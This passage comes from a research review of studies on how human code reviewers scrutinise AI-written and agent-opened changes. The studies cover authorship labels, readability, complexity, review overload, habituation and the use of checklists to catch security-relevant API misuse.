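Both accounts describe deference, which means accepting code with less checking because of who or what wrote it, or because it reads well. Trust in the author and ease of reading are separate causes, so researchers have to test them separately. People often confuse these two with a third cause, complexity. A reviewer who can't follow a complicated change may give up and approve it without trusting the author at all. In that case the code most at risk is hard to follow, whereas deference due to ease of reading puts clear code at risk.

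### The same code under different labels

The cleanest way to test trust in the author is to show people the same code, sometimes labeled as written by a person and sometimes as written by a machine.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but in two of the files a notice attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. Different participants saw the notice on different passages, so the researchers could compare how participants read the same lines with and without it.

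The notice made people look longer. On a complex 25-line passage, they looked for about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, they looked for about 5 extra seconds, and on very short or simple passages the notice made little difference. The main estimate from the researchers' model is 0.33 on a natural-log scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56), which corresponds to about 39% more gaze time (9% to 75%).

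Khojah and colleagues also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The notice changed the average jump by about 1%, with an interval from 7% shorter to 11% longer. They conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without being more thorough. This may be a little harsh, because reading a passage twice involves more checking than reading it once, but the jumps are the same length.

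Besides naming an author, the notice highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Of the 32 participants, 14 used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Unlabelled passages had no highlighting or prompt, so part of the extra time may have been due to these additions rather than the belief that a model wrote the code.

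The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score whether anyone found them. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, though they may have kept looking because they had found a bug. In another experiment they cite, by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they thought a patch was machine-made. That shift is bad for catching API misuse, because an insecure call usually passes its tests.

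Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, measured opinions of the code instead of gaze. They had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four snippets. For each snippet, the review page randomly presented the author as a junior or a principal engineer. The commit message, a short note describing the change, stated whether the author had used AI.

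The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. But engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior's work. The experiment could therefore detect small effects of who wrote the code, which makes the null result for AI more convincing. The null result is not conclusive, because some engineers may have overlooked the disclosure. Only 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback on the AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code. The disclosure also described a person who had used AI as a tool, and reviewers might react differently to an agent working alone.

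The seniority result may matter for coding models because a model's change often arrives under the name of the person who prompted it. If that person is a principal engineer, reviewers may rate the code as more secure than if a junior had submitted the same output. But the effect on security ratings was small, and it was one of many secondary results. Reviewers also left about as many comments for juniors as for seniors, so their lower opinion of the juniors' code did not obviously lead them to check it more.

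Older experiments found more suspicion of AI. Butler and colleagues describe one by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI themselves. At Microsoft, nearly 98% of the participants used AI to generate code. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, student reviewers accepted fewer patches when the patches were labeled as machine-written, but the machine was an automated repair tool from before large language models. Suspicion of AI-written code seems to fade as reviewers get used to the tools, so results from a few years ago probably overstate how suspicious reviewers are now.

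Singh, Sovrano and colleagues measured more directly whether reviewers approve bad code, which matters more than their ratings or gaze, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). They asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others, and a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. Labels may still matter, but a very large effect would have been hard to miss with 385 participants.

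### Choosing between two security patches

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, did find that labels affected decisions. They recruited 111 master's students, most of whom had attended classes on software security, and 14 professionals. After excluding people who withheld consent or failed attention checks, they analysed responses from 79 students and all 14 professionals.

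Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities from Java projects, with two patches for each. One vulnerability resembles the AES example because an XML parser read external files unless the programmer switched this off. Participants rated both patches and picked one. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again. GPT-4o had written one patch in every pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

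| Participants who switched patches | Told a model wrote their choice | Told a person wrote their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 158 (19.0%) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 32 of 186 (17.2%) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |

The right-hand column shows how often people changed their minds even though the label gave them no reason to, unless they preferred machine-written code. The label's effect is therefore the difference between the columns, about 11 percentage points overall. Some participants openly said that they preferred the human's work, but in more than 70% of the explanations, people did not comment on who had written the patches and mostly repeated or extended their original reasons.

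Professionals switched equally often under both labels, and Iannone and colleagues suggest that they were indifferent to who wrote the patch, but fourteen people are too few to establish that. With 28 choices under each label, the 95% interval for the difference extends roughly 13 points either way, which just includes the 12.7-point gap among students.

The experiment also did not test whether labels lead people to approve insecure code. All eight patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each one fixed the vulnerability, so anyone who switched exchanged one working patch for another. If the human's patch had been flawed, the same prejudice in favor of human authors would have made the software less secure.

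### When knowing the author improved the work

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the only result here in which telling people where code came from changed how well they dealt with errors. The researchers gave 28 university participants three small Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only half of them where the code came from. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code.

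Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code were better at checking and repairing it. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a higher mental workload. The other participants often did not realise that a model had written the code.

This is the opposite of deference to a machine. If the effect holds for security flaws, telling reviewers that a model wrote a change would be an easy way to make them more careful. But each group had only 14 people, and most had little experience of Java. The errors were also ordinary, such as a lion with a feather colour in a program for managing a zoo. Extra effort helps with an error like that because everyone knows that lions have fur, but it may help much less when a reviewer doesn't know Java's AES default.

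None of these experiments found that reviewers were, on average, more lenient because they thought a machine had written the code. When labelling code as machine-written had any effect, it made people look longer, work harder or prefer a human's version. Trust in the machine as an author is therefore the least supported explanation for missed flaws.

However, an average can hide differences between people. One test manager in Khojah and colleagues' experiment trusted AI-written code more than human code and said they paid little attention to the labelled passages unless they had extra time. Others expected models to make logical errors and looked for those. If a team has as many trusting reviewers as suspicious ones, a label could have no average effect and still change which reviewer catches a flaw.

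Trust also affected what people looked for. Participants with more trust in AI expected it to make few logical errors and focused on readability and coding conventions. A reviewer with those priorities might read an API call carefully and correct its formatting without checking whether the call is safe.

### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Surveys suggest that reviewers are much more suspicious of AI-written code than of human-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% of practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and most also wanted more evidence. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

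Respondents also accepted different evidence as sufficient for approving AI-written and human-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose reasoning through critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Respondents also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written. This is sensible, but it helps with API misuse only if the reviewer knows which cases are critical, such as a nonce counter that restarts.

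*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its survey asked people how willing they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, respondents were less willing when AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 people gave the AI-written version a lower rating and 21 gave it a higher one. The study found no evidence that the size of this difference depended on respondents' experience of code review.

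These answers don't match the behaviour in the experiments very well. If many more reviewers block AI-written changes when in doubt, the AI label should have made Singh's participants reject more revisions, but it had no supported effect. Khojah's participants often said they had read labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it longer, but they scanned it the same way as unlabelled code. Twenty of the 32 said their approach had not changed, yet they too tended to pay some extra attention to the labelled passages.

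The design of the surveys probably explains part of the mismatch. People who answer the same question about both human code and AI code can see what the researchers are comparing and may feel that their answers ought to differ. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats its differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship, because its question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

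But the surveys and experiments also cover different situations. Survey respondents may picture an AI-written pull request as a large change from a stranger who can't explain it. The experiments changed only a label. Both results could be correct if reviewers distrust what usually accompanies AI-written code, such as missing explanations and unclear ownership, rather than AI itself. In that case, a small, well-explained change from a trusted colleague might get no extra scrutiny even if a model wrote every line.

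A company would be mistaken to rely on its reviewers' stated caution as a safeguard. Reviewers who want more evidence may not obtain it, and they may not recognise an insecure call when they see one.

### Developers who write code with an assistant

People often cite experiments on AI assistants as evidence that developers trust machines too much. The two best-known ones seem to disagree.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks. Everyone could search the web. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, was available to 33 of them but not to the other 14. The analysis covers five tasks: encrypting text, signing a message, opening files only within a permitted folder, adding a record to a database, and formatting a number in C. The people with the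 assistant wrote insecure solutions more often in four of the five tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

The other experiment, *Lost at C* (2023), found almost no harm. Sandoval (2026) recounts in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that he and his colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted students introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

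The results most likely disagree because the tasks differed. Several of Perry's tasks had participants choose and use a security-relevant API, such as a cryptographic library or a database call. The shopping list mainly required careful memory management, which is difficult in C with or without help. Sandoval points out that when nearly everyone makes mistakes, an assistant can't make things much worse. If 90% of unassisted programs had a certain bug, for instance, the assistant could raise the figure by at most 10 points. Sandoval also expects that the answer could differ for web applications, where injection flaws are more common.

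Perry and colleagues' C task supports this explanation, since it was the one on which they saw mixed effects, roughly in line with *Lost at C*. They also note that the students in *Lost at C* used a less powerful version of Codex with fixed settings. That is unlikely to explain the milder result, because a weaker model should do more harm to security. Chance may also have contributed, especially since Perry and colleagues' unassisted group had only 14 people.

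Perry's experiment is the more relevant of the two to API misuse, but its effect size is out of date because it used Codex, which is several generations old. Newer models make fewer API misuse errors, though still many.

Neither experiment shows that developers checked the assistant's code less carefully than they would have checked anyone else's. The security of their code also depends on the quality of the suggestions. Suppose 60% of an assistant's suggestions are insecure, compared with 40% of examples found on the web. If people copy from both equally uncritically, those with the assistant will write less secure code even if they trust it no more than a website. Perry's finding about confidence is better evidence of misplaced trust, but it concerns people's confidence in work they had just finished themselves.

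Accepting a suggestion also differs from reviewing somebody else's change. A developer who rejects a suggestion has to write the code or find another source, while a reviewer can send the change back to its author. Reviewers should be more critical because their task is to judge the code, whereas developers usually see a suggestion as a step towards finishing a task. But the developer knows what they asked for and can run the result, while the reviewer sees a finished change and may know little about how it was made.

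Spinellis also argues that before AI, programmers had to understand unfamiliar code well enough to change it, or their change would usually fail. At least one person therefore understood each change to some extent, even if the reviewer did not. Someone who submits a model's code no longer needs that understanding, because the change can pass its tests without it. Reviewers could then be as careful as before and still let through more flaws, because authors have caught fewer. If Perry's result about confidence carries over, authors may also sincerely assure reviewers that such code is secure.

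### Code that is easy to read

Polished code could mislead reviewers even if they have no opinion about its author. People tend to judge how well they understand something partly by how easy it feels to process. Spinellis mentions this feeling of ease as one of the signals that reviewers rely on, and it may lead them to stop checking too early.

There is good evidence that readability affects which code people choose. At the end of Iannone and colleagues' experiment, 80 of the 93 participants said overall readability had influenced their choice of patch, and 76 said code comments had. In their written explanations, participants cited security in 45% of cases and ease of understanding in 36%. The professionals among them cited ease of understanding more often (43%) than security (27%).

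The professionals may have taken security for granted, as Iannone and colleagues suggest, because they knew both patches had passed the tests. That would be reasonable in this experiment, where all the patches were sound, but risky in ordinary review.

In a few explanations, participants said they chose the patch they found harder to understand because it checked its input more strictly. These participants had noticed a difference in security, so they could weigh it against readability. Deference is a worry mainly when readable code keeps reviewers from noticing a security problem.

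Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments affect programmers' adoption of AI-generated code. They asked 173 programmers to solve a short problem in JavaScript, then showed them an AI-generated solution, with or without comments, and let them revise their answer. The researchers measured how closely each final answer resembled the AI's solution, which is more reliable than asking people whether they had used it. They expected comments to increase adoption by making the code easier to understand. Comments had a significant effect on adoption, and the effect did not depend on the programmer's expertise.

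The result about expertise fits the puzzle experiments, in which general experience gave no clear protection. But Li and colleagues studied people writing code, and their experiment was not designed to test whether comments lead people to accept errors. It is good practice for people to adopt a solution because its comments helped them understand it. This becomes deference only if the solution is flawed and they would have rejected it without the comments.

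Two older findings hint that this could happen. Li and colleagues cite a study in which comments made code seem more readable, whatever their quality. Khojah and colleagues cite one in which people's eyes rested for less time on code with less nesting, while the total time they spent did not depend on whether the code's logic was correct. People may therefore spend less effort on code that looks clear without first finding out whether it is correct. But spending less time on simple code can be efficient, since there is less to work out.

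It is therefore plausible that reviewers miss flaws because the code is easy to read, but the evidence is only indirect. This explanation deserves more attention than trust in the machine, because models tend to write well-commented code. Tang and colleagues reported that Copilot's code typically had more comments than human code, and stronger syntax but weaker logic. Experiments that change only the label on the code can't show whether readability matters, because the code is equally easy to read under every label.

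### Code that is hard to follow

Of the three causes, complexity has the most direct experimental support. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers who reviewed more complex code accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often. The effect did not measurably depend on whether the label named a person or an AI.

A reviewer may accept more incorrect revisions for two reasons. They may be less able to tell good revisions from bad ones, or they may become more willing to accept anything. The share of correct revisions that they accept can separate these explanations, as these invented figures show:

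| | Correct revisions accepted | Incorrect revisions accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 80% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Complex code, reviewers more willing to accept | 90% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Complex code, reviewers less able to judge | 65% | 45% | 0.5 |

*d*′ measures how well a reviewer distinguishes good code from bad. In both complex cases, reviewers approve 45% of the incorrect revisions, but the remedies differ. A warning might help reviewers who have become too willing to accept, while reviewers who can't follow the code need smaller changes, better explanations or more time.

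Singh and colleagues proposed that complex code overloads reviewers, who then rely on rough rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion they see. If a label were one of those rules of thumb, it should have mattered most for complex code, but the results don't support this.

A game developer in Khojah's experiment said that when a person writes something strangely complex, "there's probably a reason behind it", whereas the same complexity from an AI looks suspicious. This attitude may explain why the notice lengthened gaze most on complex passages, but Singh's results suggest that such suspicion doesn't reliably change the decision.

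Complexity had opposite effects in the Java and Python puzzles, so the finding also calls for some caution. Singh's participants decided whether to accept a revision that somebody else had proposed in response to a review comment. Accepting it took a single action, which is more tempting than approving a whole pull request. A reviewer who has to find the problem unaided may respond to complexity differently.

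For API misuse, complexity matters most when the evidence of a flaw is spread out, as with the restarting nonce counter in the cash machine program. Complexity can't explain why a reviewer misses the AES default, which fits on one line. Simplifying that code would not help a reviewer who doesn't know the default, and might make them trust the code more.

### Whether anyone measured detection of API misuse

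No experiment in this group scored whether reviewers detected security-relevant API misuse in model-written code. Several came close.

Iannone and colleagues used real vulnerabilities and real model output, but every patch worked, so there was no flaw to detect. Tang and colleagues scored how people handled a model's real errors, but these were not security errors. Perry and colleagues identified insecure cryptographic code, but participants had written it themselves, with or without help. Butler and colleagues included one AI-generated snippet, a game of noughts and crosses, but planted bugs only in the other three. They analysed the number of comments, not how many of the bugs people found.

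The earlier experiments with planted vulnerabilities provide the missing measure of detection but did not compare human and machine labels. Combining the two designs would be fairly simple. Researchers could show reviewers model-written changes, some with a known misuse and some clean ones to measure false alarms, and vary only what they say about the author. To test the effect of ease of reading as well, they would have to compare clear and less clear versions of the same change under the same label.

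The main obstacle is the number of participants. Suppose reviewers catch a misuse 40% of the time when they think a person wrote the code and 30% of the time when they think a model did. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one flawed change per reviewer, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350 people.

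The two groups together would need about 700 people. Singh's 385 developers were split across several conditions, and the eye-tracking and repair studies had about 30 people each. Most of these experiments were probably too small to detect a drop of ten points, which would matter to a company that merges thousands of changes a year. Fewer people would be needed if each reviewed several changes, but reviewers who find one planted flaw may start to look for more.

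## Records of how model-written changes are reviewed in practice

Experiments on code review have had tens or hundreds of participants, while software projects keep records of hundreds of thousands of reviews. These records cover months or years, so they can show whether reviewers change their habits as they get used to agents' code. They show what reviewers did, such as approving a change or commenting on it, but seldom what reviewers overlooked. None of the studies of model-written changes below measures how often reviewers catch API misuse.

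### Flaws that reviewers caught and missed before coding agents

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's operating system for laptops, between 2011 and 2019, so the code predates coding agents.

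To find the caught flaws, the researchers searched the comments in about 405,000 reviews for 105 security-related words and read the likely matches. For the missed flaws, they started from 239 security defects that the project had later fixed, and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them. Some of the results are:

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous function, such as `strcpy` | 53 | 0 |
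| Resource not properly released | 71 | 4 |
| Parts of a program that run at once without proper coordination | 109 | 13 |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Poor input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Weak access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| No proper check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws that are visible in a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of the program. This fits the earlier evidence. Most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed the unchecked quantity, an input validation flaw, and a reviewer who read only the sending function could not have seen that the nonce counter restarted.

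The shares in the table are not detection rates, however, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. Suppose they found a share *a* of the flaws of some type that reviewers caught, and a share *b* of those that reviewers missed. The odds of a catch in their sample are then

observed odds = (*a*/*b*) × true odds.

Comparisons between types are safer because *a*/*b* cancels out if it is the same for both. The observed odds are 71/4 (about 18) for unreleased resources and 9/72 (0.125) for input validation, a ratio of 142. The real ratio could be very different, but only a large distortion would reverse the order.

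The perfect score for dangerous functions deserves more suspicion, because Oliveira and colleagues use `strcpy` as an example of a blindspot, and it would be surprising if reviewers never missed it. The search words included `strcpy` and several similar names, which made comments about these functions especially easy to find. Also, if reviewers missed a `strcpy` and the bug was later discovered as a memory error, the table may list it under memory errors.

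The search words also included "cipher", "nonce" and "salt", but none of the study's 15 categories is specifically about cryptography, so the study provides little evidence about flaws like the AES default.

Paul and colleagues also tested which features of a review were associated with catching a flaw. The best predictor was the number of directories the change touched, and each extra directory lowered the odds of a catch by 24%. The odds were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix. Reviewers did better if they had done more of the file's earlier reviews, or if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. Reviewers of an agent's code may lose the second advantage, because they and the agent have no history of reviewing each other's work. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

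People who had done more reviews in the project were more likely to miss the flaw. The odds ratio for catching it was 0.99 per earlier review, which would compound to about 0.37 over 100 reviews. Reviewing experience also stood for coding experience in the statistical model because the two were closely correlated. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, hurried reviews, or a lack of security skills that ordinary reviewing does not teach as possible explanations. The project may also have assigned its hardest changes to its most experienced reviewers, so the result doesn't justify preferring novices. But like the experiments, it provides no evidence that general experience helps reviewers catch security flaws.

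Longer reviews also caught more flaws, but finding a flaw can itself prolong a review because the code's author has to fix it. Flaws were slightly more likely to get through when reviewers had written more comments on the file. In the newer studies, a long review or a large number of comments is therefore not good evidence that anyone checked the security of the code.

### How reviewers treat agents' security changes

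Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, nearly all in the first three quarters of 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, checked the 2,598 matches by hand, and kept 1,293 whose main purpose was to improve security. For comparison, they found 634 human-written security changes in the same projects.

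| | Share merged | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' security changes | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents' other changes | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| People's security changes | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People's other changes | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers scrutinize an agent's changes more closely when they concern security. Security changes received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for agents' other changes. But the security changes touched about twice as many files, and the researchers acknowledge that size explains much of the difference in merge rates. Maintainers merged security changes about as often as others when the descriptions were short or medium, but when the descriptions were long, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of the rest.

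The mix of agents matters just as much. OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of all the pull requests but fewer than a quarter of the security ones, and maintainers merged a far larger share of its pull requests than of those from GitHub's Copilot or Cognition's Devin. If maintainers had merged each agent's security changes at the same rate as its other changes, they would have merged about 64% of them overall. The mix therefore accounts for most of the fall in the merge rate from 77.3% to 61.5%, so the overall figures are weak evidence that maintainers are more cautious about security changes.

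The 0.11 hours in the table is less than seven minutes. For Codex alone, the median for changes unrelated to security was about one minute, which is too short to review much code. Developers often start Codex themselves, so some may have read the code before the pull request existed. Others may have merged it without reading it, and the two cases can't be told apart from the timestamps.

The study also looked for early signs that maintainers would reject a security change. Rejected changes tended to be larger and to have longer titles, while security terms in the title made little difference. Even the most accurate prediction model was right only 71% of the time on the test set, where always guessing "merged" would have been right 62% of the time. This suggests that most of the reasons for rejection did not appear in the title or description.

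None of this measures whether reviewers catch API misuse. "Security-related" describes what a change was for, so a change that adds encrypted backups with an insecure cipher mode could count as a security improvement. An agent could make the same mistake in a file-export feature, which the search would probably have skipped. A rejection also doesn't mean that the reviewer found a flaw.

### Comments and approvals as reviewers get used to agents

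Reviewers' comments should reveal more than merge rates do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Only 6,519 of these (2.3%) began with a person commenting on an agent's code.

Review conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments. The difference is only about a fifth of a comment, and some of the extra comments were the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it could not. The extra length therefore isn't good evidence of closer checking.

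Requests for clarification also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). This could matter for API misuse, since a reviewer who asks why a call has no cipher mode may uncover the problem without knowing the answer. But the records contain only conversations, so they omit any reviewer who read an insecure call and approved it without comment.

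Reviewers may also become less careful after approving many acceptable changes. The labelling experiments couldn't test this because each participant reviewed only a few pieces of code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents between January and July 2025. It compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews.

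The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share formally requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the rest were comments without a verdict. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

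They think habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern. Their most useful check compares agents' changes with human-written ones in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's, but by June the share was about 10 percentage points higher for agents. The approval rate for human-written changes fell over that time, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

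However, the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They point out that the reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments the most, and argue that this suggests less effort. But people usually write less when they approve a change than when they object to it, so more approvals would lead to fewer comments anyway. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The study is a good reason to test for habituation, for example by planting known flaws among the changes that long-serving reviewers receive, but it doesn't establish that reviewers now miss more flaws.

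### When the number of changes doubles

The evidence that reviewers are overloaded is stronger. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

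The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated AI review replaced much of the missing human review.

If those shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number of written human reviews also rose, from 39 to about 65, but did not keep up with the number of pull requests.

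The decline in review affected code in general, not AI-written code in particular. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. This fits the experiments in which an AI label did not make reviewers more lenient.

Other companies and projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the others. Some of this decline may reflect longer changes rather than less careful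 reading.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 forum posts, including one from a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day. Another poster described an AI-written change that skipped most of a program's authorisation checks. The researchers found the discussions by searching for "AI slop", so they mostly collected complaints. But Newman and colleagues also heard of tired reviewers and shallow or skipped reviews when they surveyed a random sample of developers who review code.

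### Why few reverts do not mean few vulnerabilities

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts increased as developers' output grew, but more slowly than pull requests overall, so their share fell slightly. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, because teams often revert a change that breaks something. But an insecure API call usually works, so nobody has a reason to revert it until someone discovers the flaw, which may take years. By then, the team may well fix it with a new change instead.

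A revert rate can reveal little about how much API misuse reviewers miss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company reverts 20 of every 1,000 changes for other reasons, and another 18 contain API misuse that reviewers missed. If the company notices and reverts one in 20 of those 18 soon enough for a study to count it, misuse adds about one revert. If reviewers then missed twice as many, the total would rise from about 21 to 22, which a researcher could not distinguish from normal variation.

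He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that reverts miss many defects. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. However, code that misuses an API but works in normal use would rarely prompt a fix that soon.

Agents' changes are also hard to compare with people's because agents and people often do different jobs. At this company, the median AI-labelled change had 66 lines and the median other change had 41, and the label may have been applied more often to safer work. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, the median security change from Codex had a 42-word description, compared with 421 words for Claude Code, which suggests that tasks also differed greatly between agents. Some "human" changes also contain model-written code that a person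 submitted under their own name. A difference in merge or revert rates may therefore reflect the type of work rather than the quality of the code or the care of its reviewers.

### What more changes mean for missed misuse

More changes can mean more missed misuse even if reviewers are as careful as ever. If a company merges *N* changes, a share *p* of them contain misuse, and reviewers detect a share *d* of those, then

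missed misuse = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain misuse. The table uses the detection rates that Braz and colleagues found for a well-known flaw and an obscure one. The last row assumes that people review only 68% of changes, as at He and colleagues' company, that misuse is equally common in the unreviewed changes, and that nothing else catches it.

| | Missed at 65% detection | Missed at 21% detection |
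|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, all reviewed | about 18 | about 40 |
| 2,000 changes, all reviewed | 35 | 79 |
| 2,000 changes, 68% reviewed | about 56 | about 86 |

In the second row, each change is exactly as risky as before, but the company has twice as many flaws in its software. To keep the original number of flaws, its reviewers would have to raise the share of misuse they detect from *d* to (1 + *d*)/2, which is from 65% to 82.5% for the famous flaw and from 21% to 60.5% for the obscure one.

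Alternatively, the code could contain half as much misuse. On the Java tasks described earlier, misuse fell by a little under half between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, so a team that already relied on GPT-4 might see little net change. A team switching from human-written to model-written code can't assume the same.

Skipping reviews does the most harm for flaws that reviewers are good at catching. It adds about 21 missed cases of the well-known flaw but only about 7 of the obscure one, because reviewers miss most cases of the obscure flaw even when they do review the code.

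## Tests of prompts, checklists and automated checkers as aids to reviewers

If experience gives reviewers little protection against blindspots, other aids might help, as researchers who ran the blindspot experiments proposed. Which aid a reviewer needs depends on why they miss the misuse. They may not be thinking about security. They may not know that the call is unsafe, and a reminder to think about security wouldn't teach them, for example, Java's default cipher mode. Or they may have too much code to read, which a checklist doesn't reduce.

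### Instructions and checklists

In the *Less is More* experiment, 150 participants, most of them working developers, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users of a web service. The code contained two flaws. It hashed passwords with MD5, and if a database query failed, it logged the whole query, including the user's unencrypted password.

One group received no instruction about security. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also received a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions adapted from a guide by OWASP, a software security foundation. The tailored checklist had seven questions, all relevant to this change. Both included questions related to the two flaws.

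| Group | Reviewers | Noticed MD5 | Noticed the logged password |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

The paper gives 61% for MD5 in the last row, but 28 of 41 is 68%. It also reports that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share who noticed MD5 roughly tripled.

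That is still a large effect for a one-sentence instruction. The instruction did not say that the code contained a vulnerability, so a company could truthfully attach it to every review. It might work less well with repeated use. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that repeated warnings can lose their effect. Every participant reviewed flawed code, so the experiment can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause on clean changes.

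The instruction mainly addresses inattention. People who missed the logged password without the instruction most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Those who missed MD5 despite the instruction most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience.

Adding a checklist made no significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. The odds of noticing MD5 were 1.3 times as high with the tailored checklist as with the instruction alone, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.1. Some participants ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

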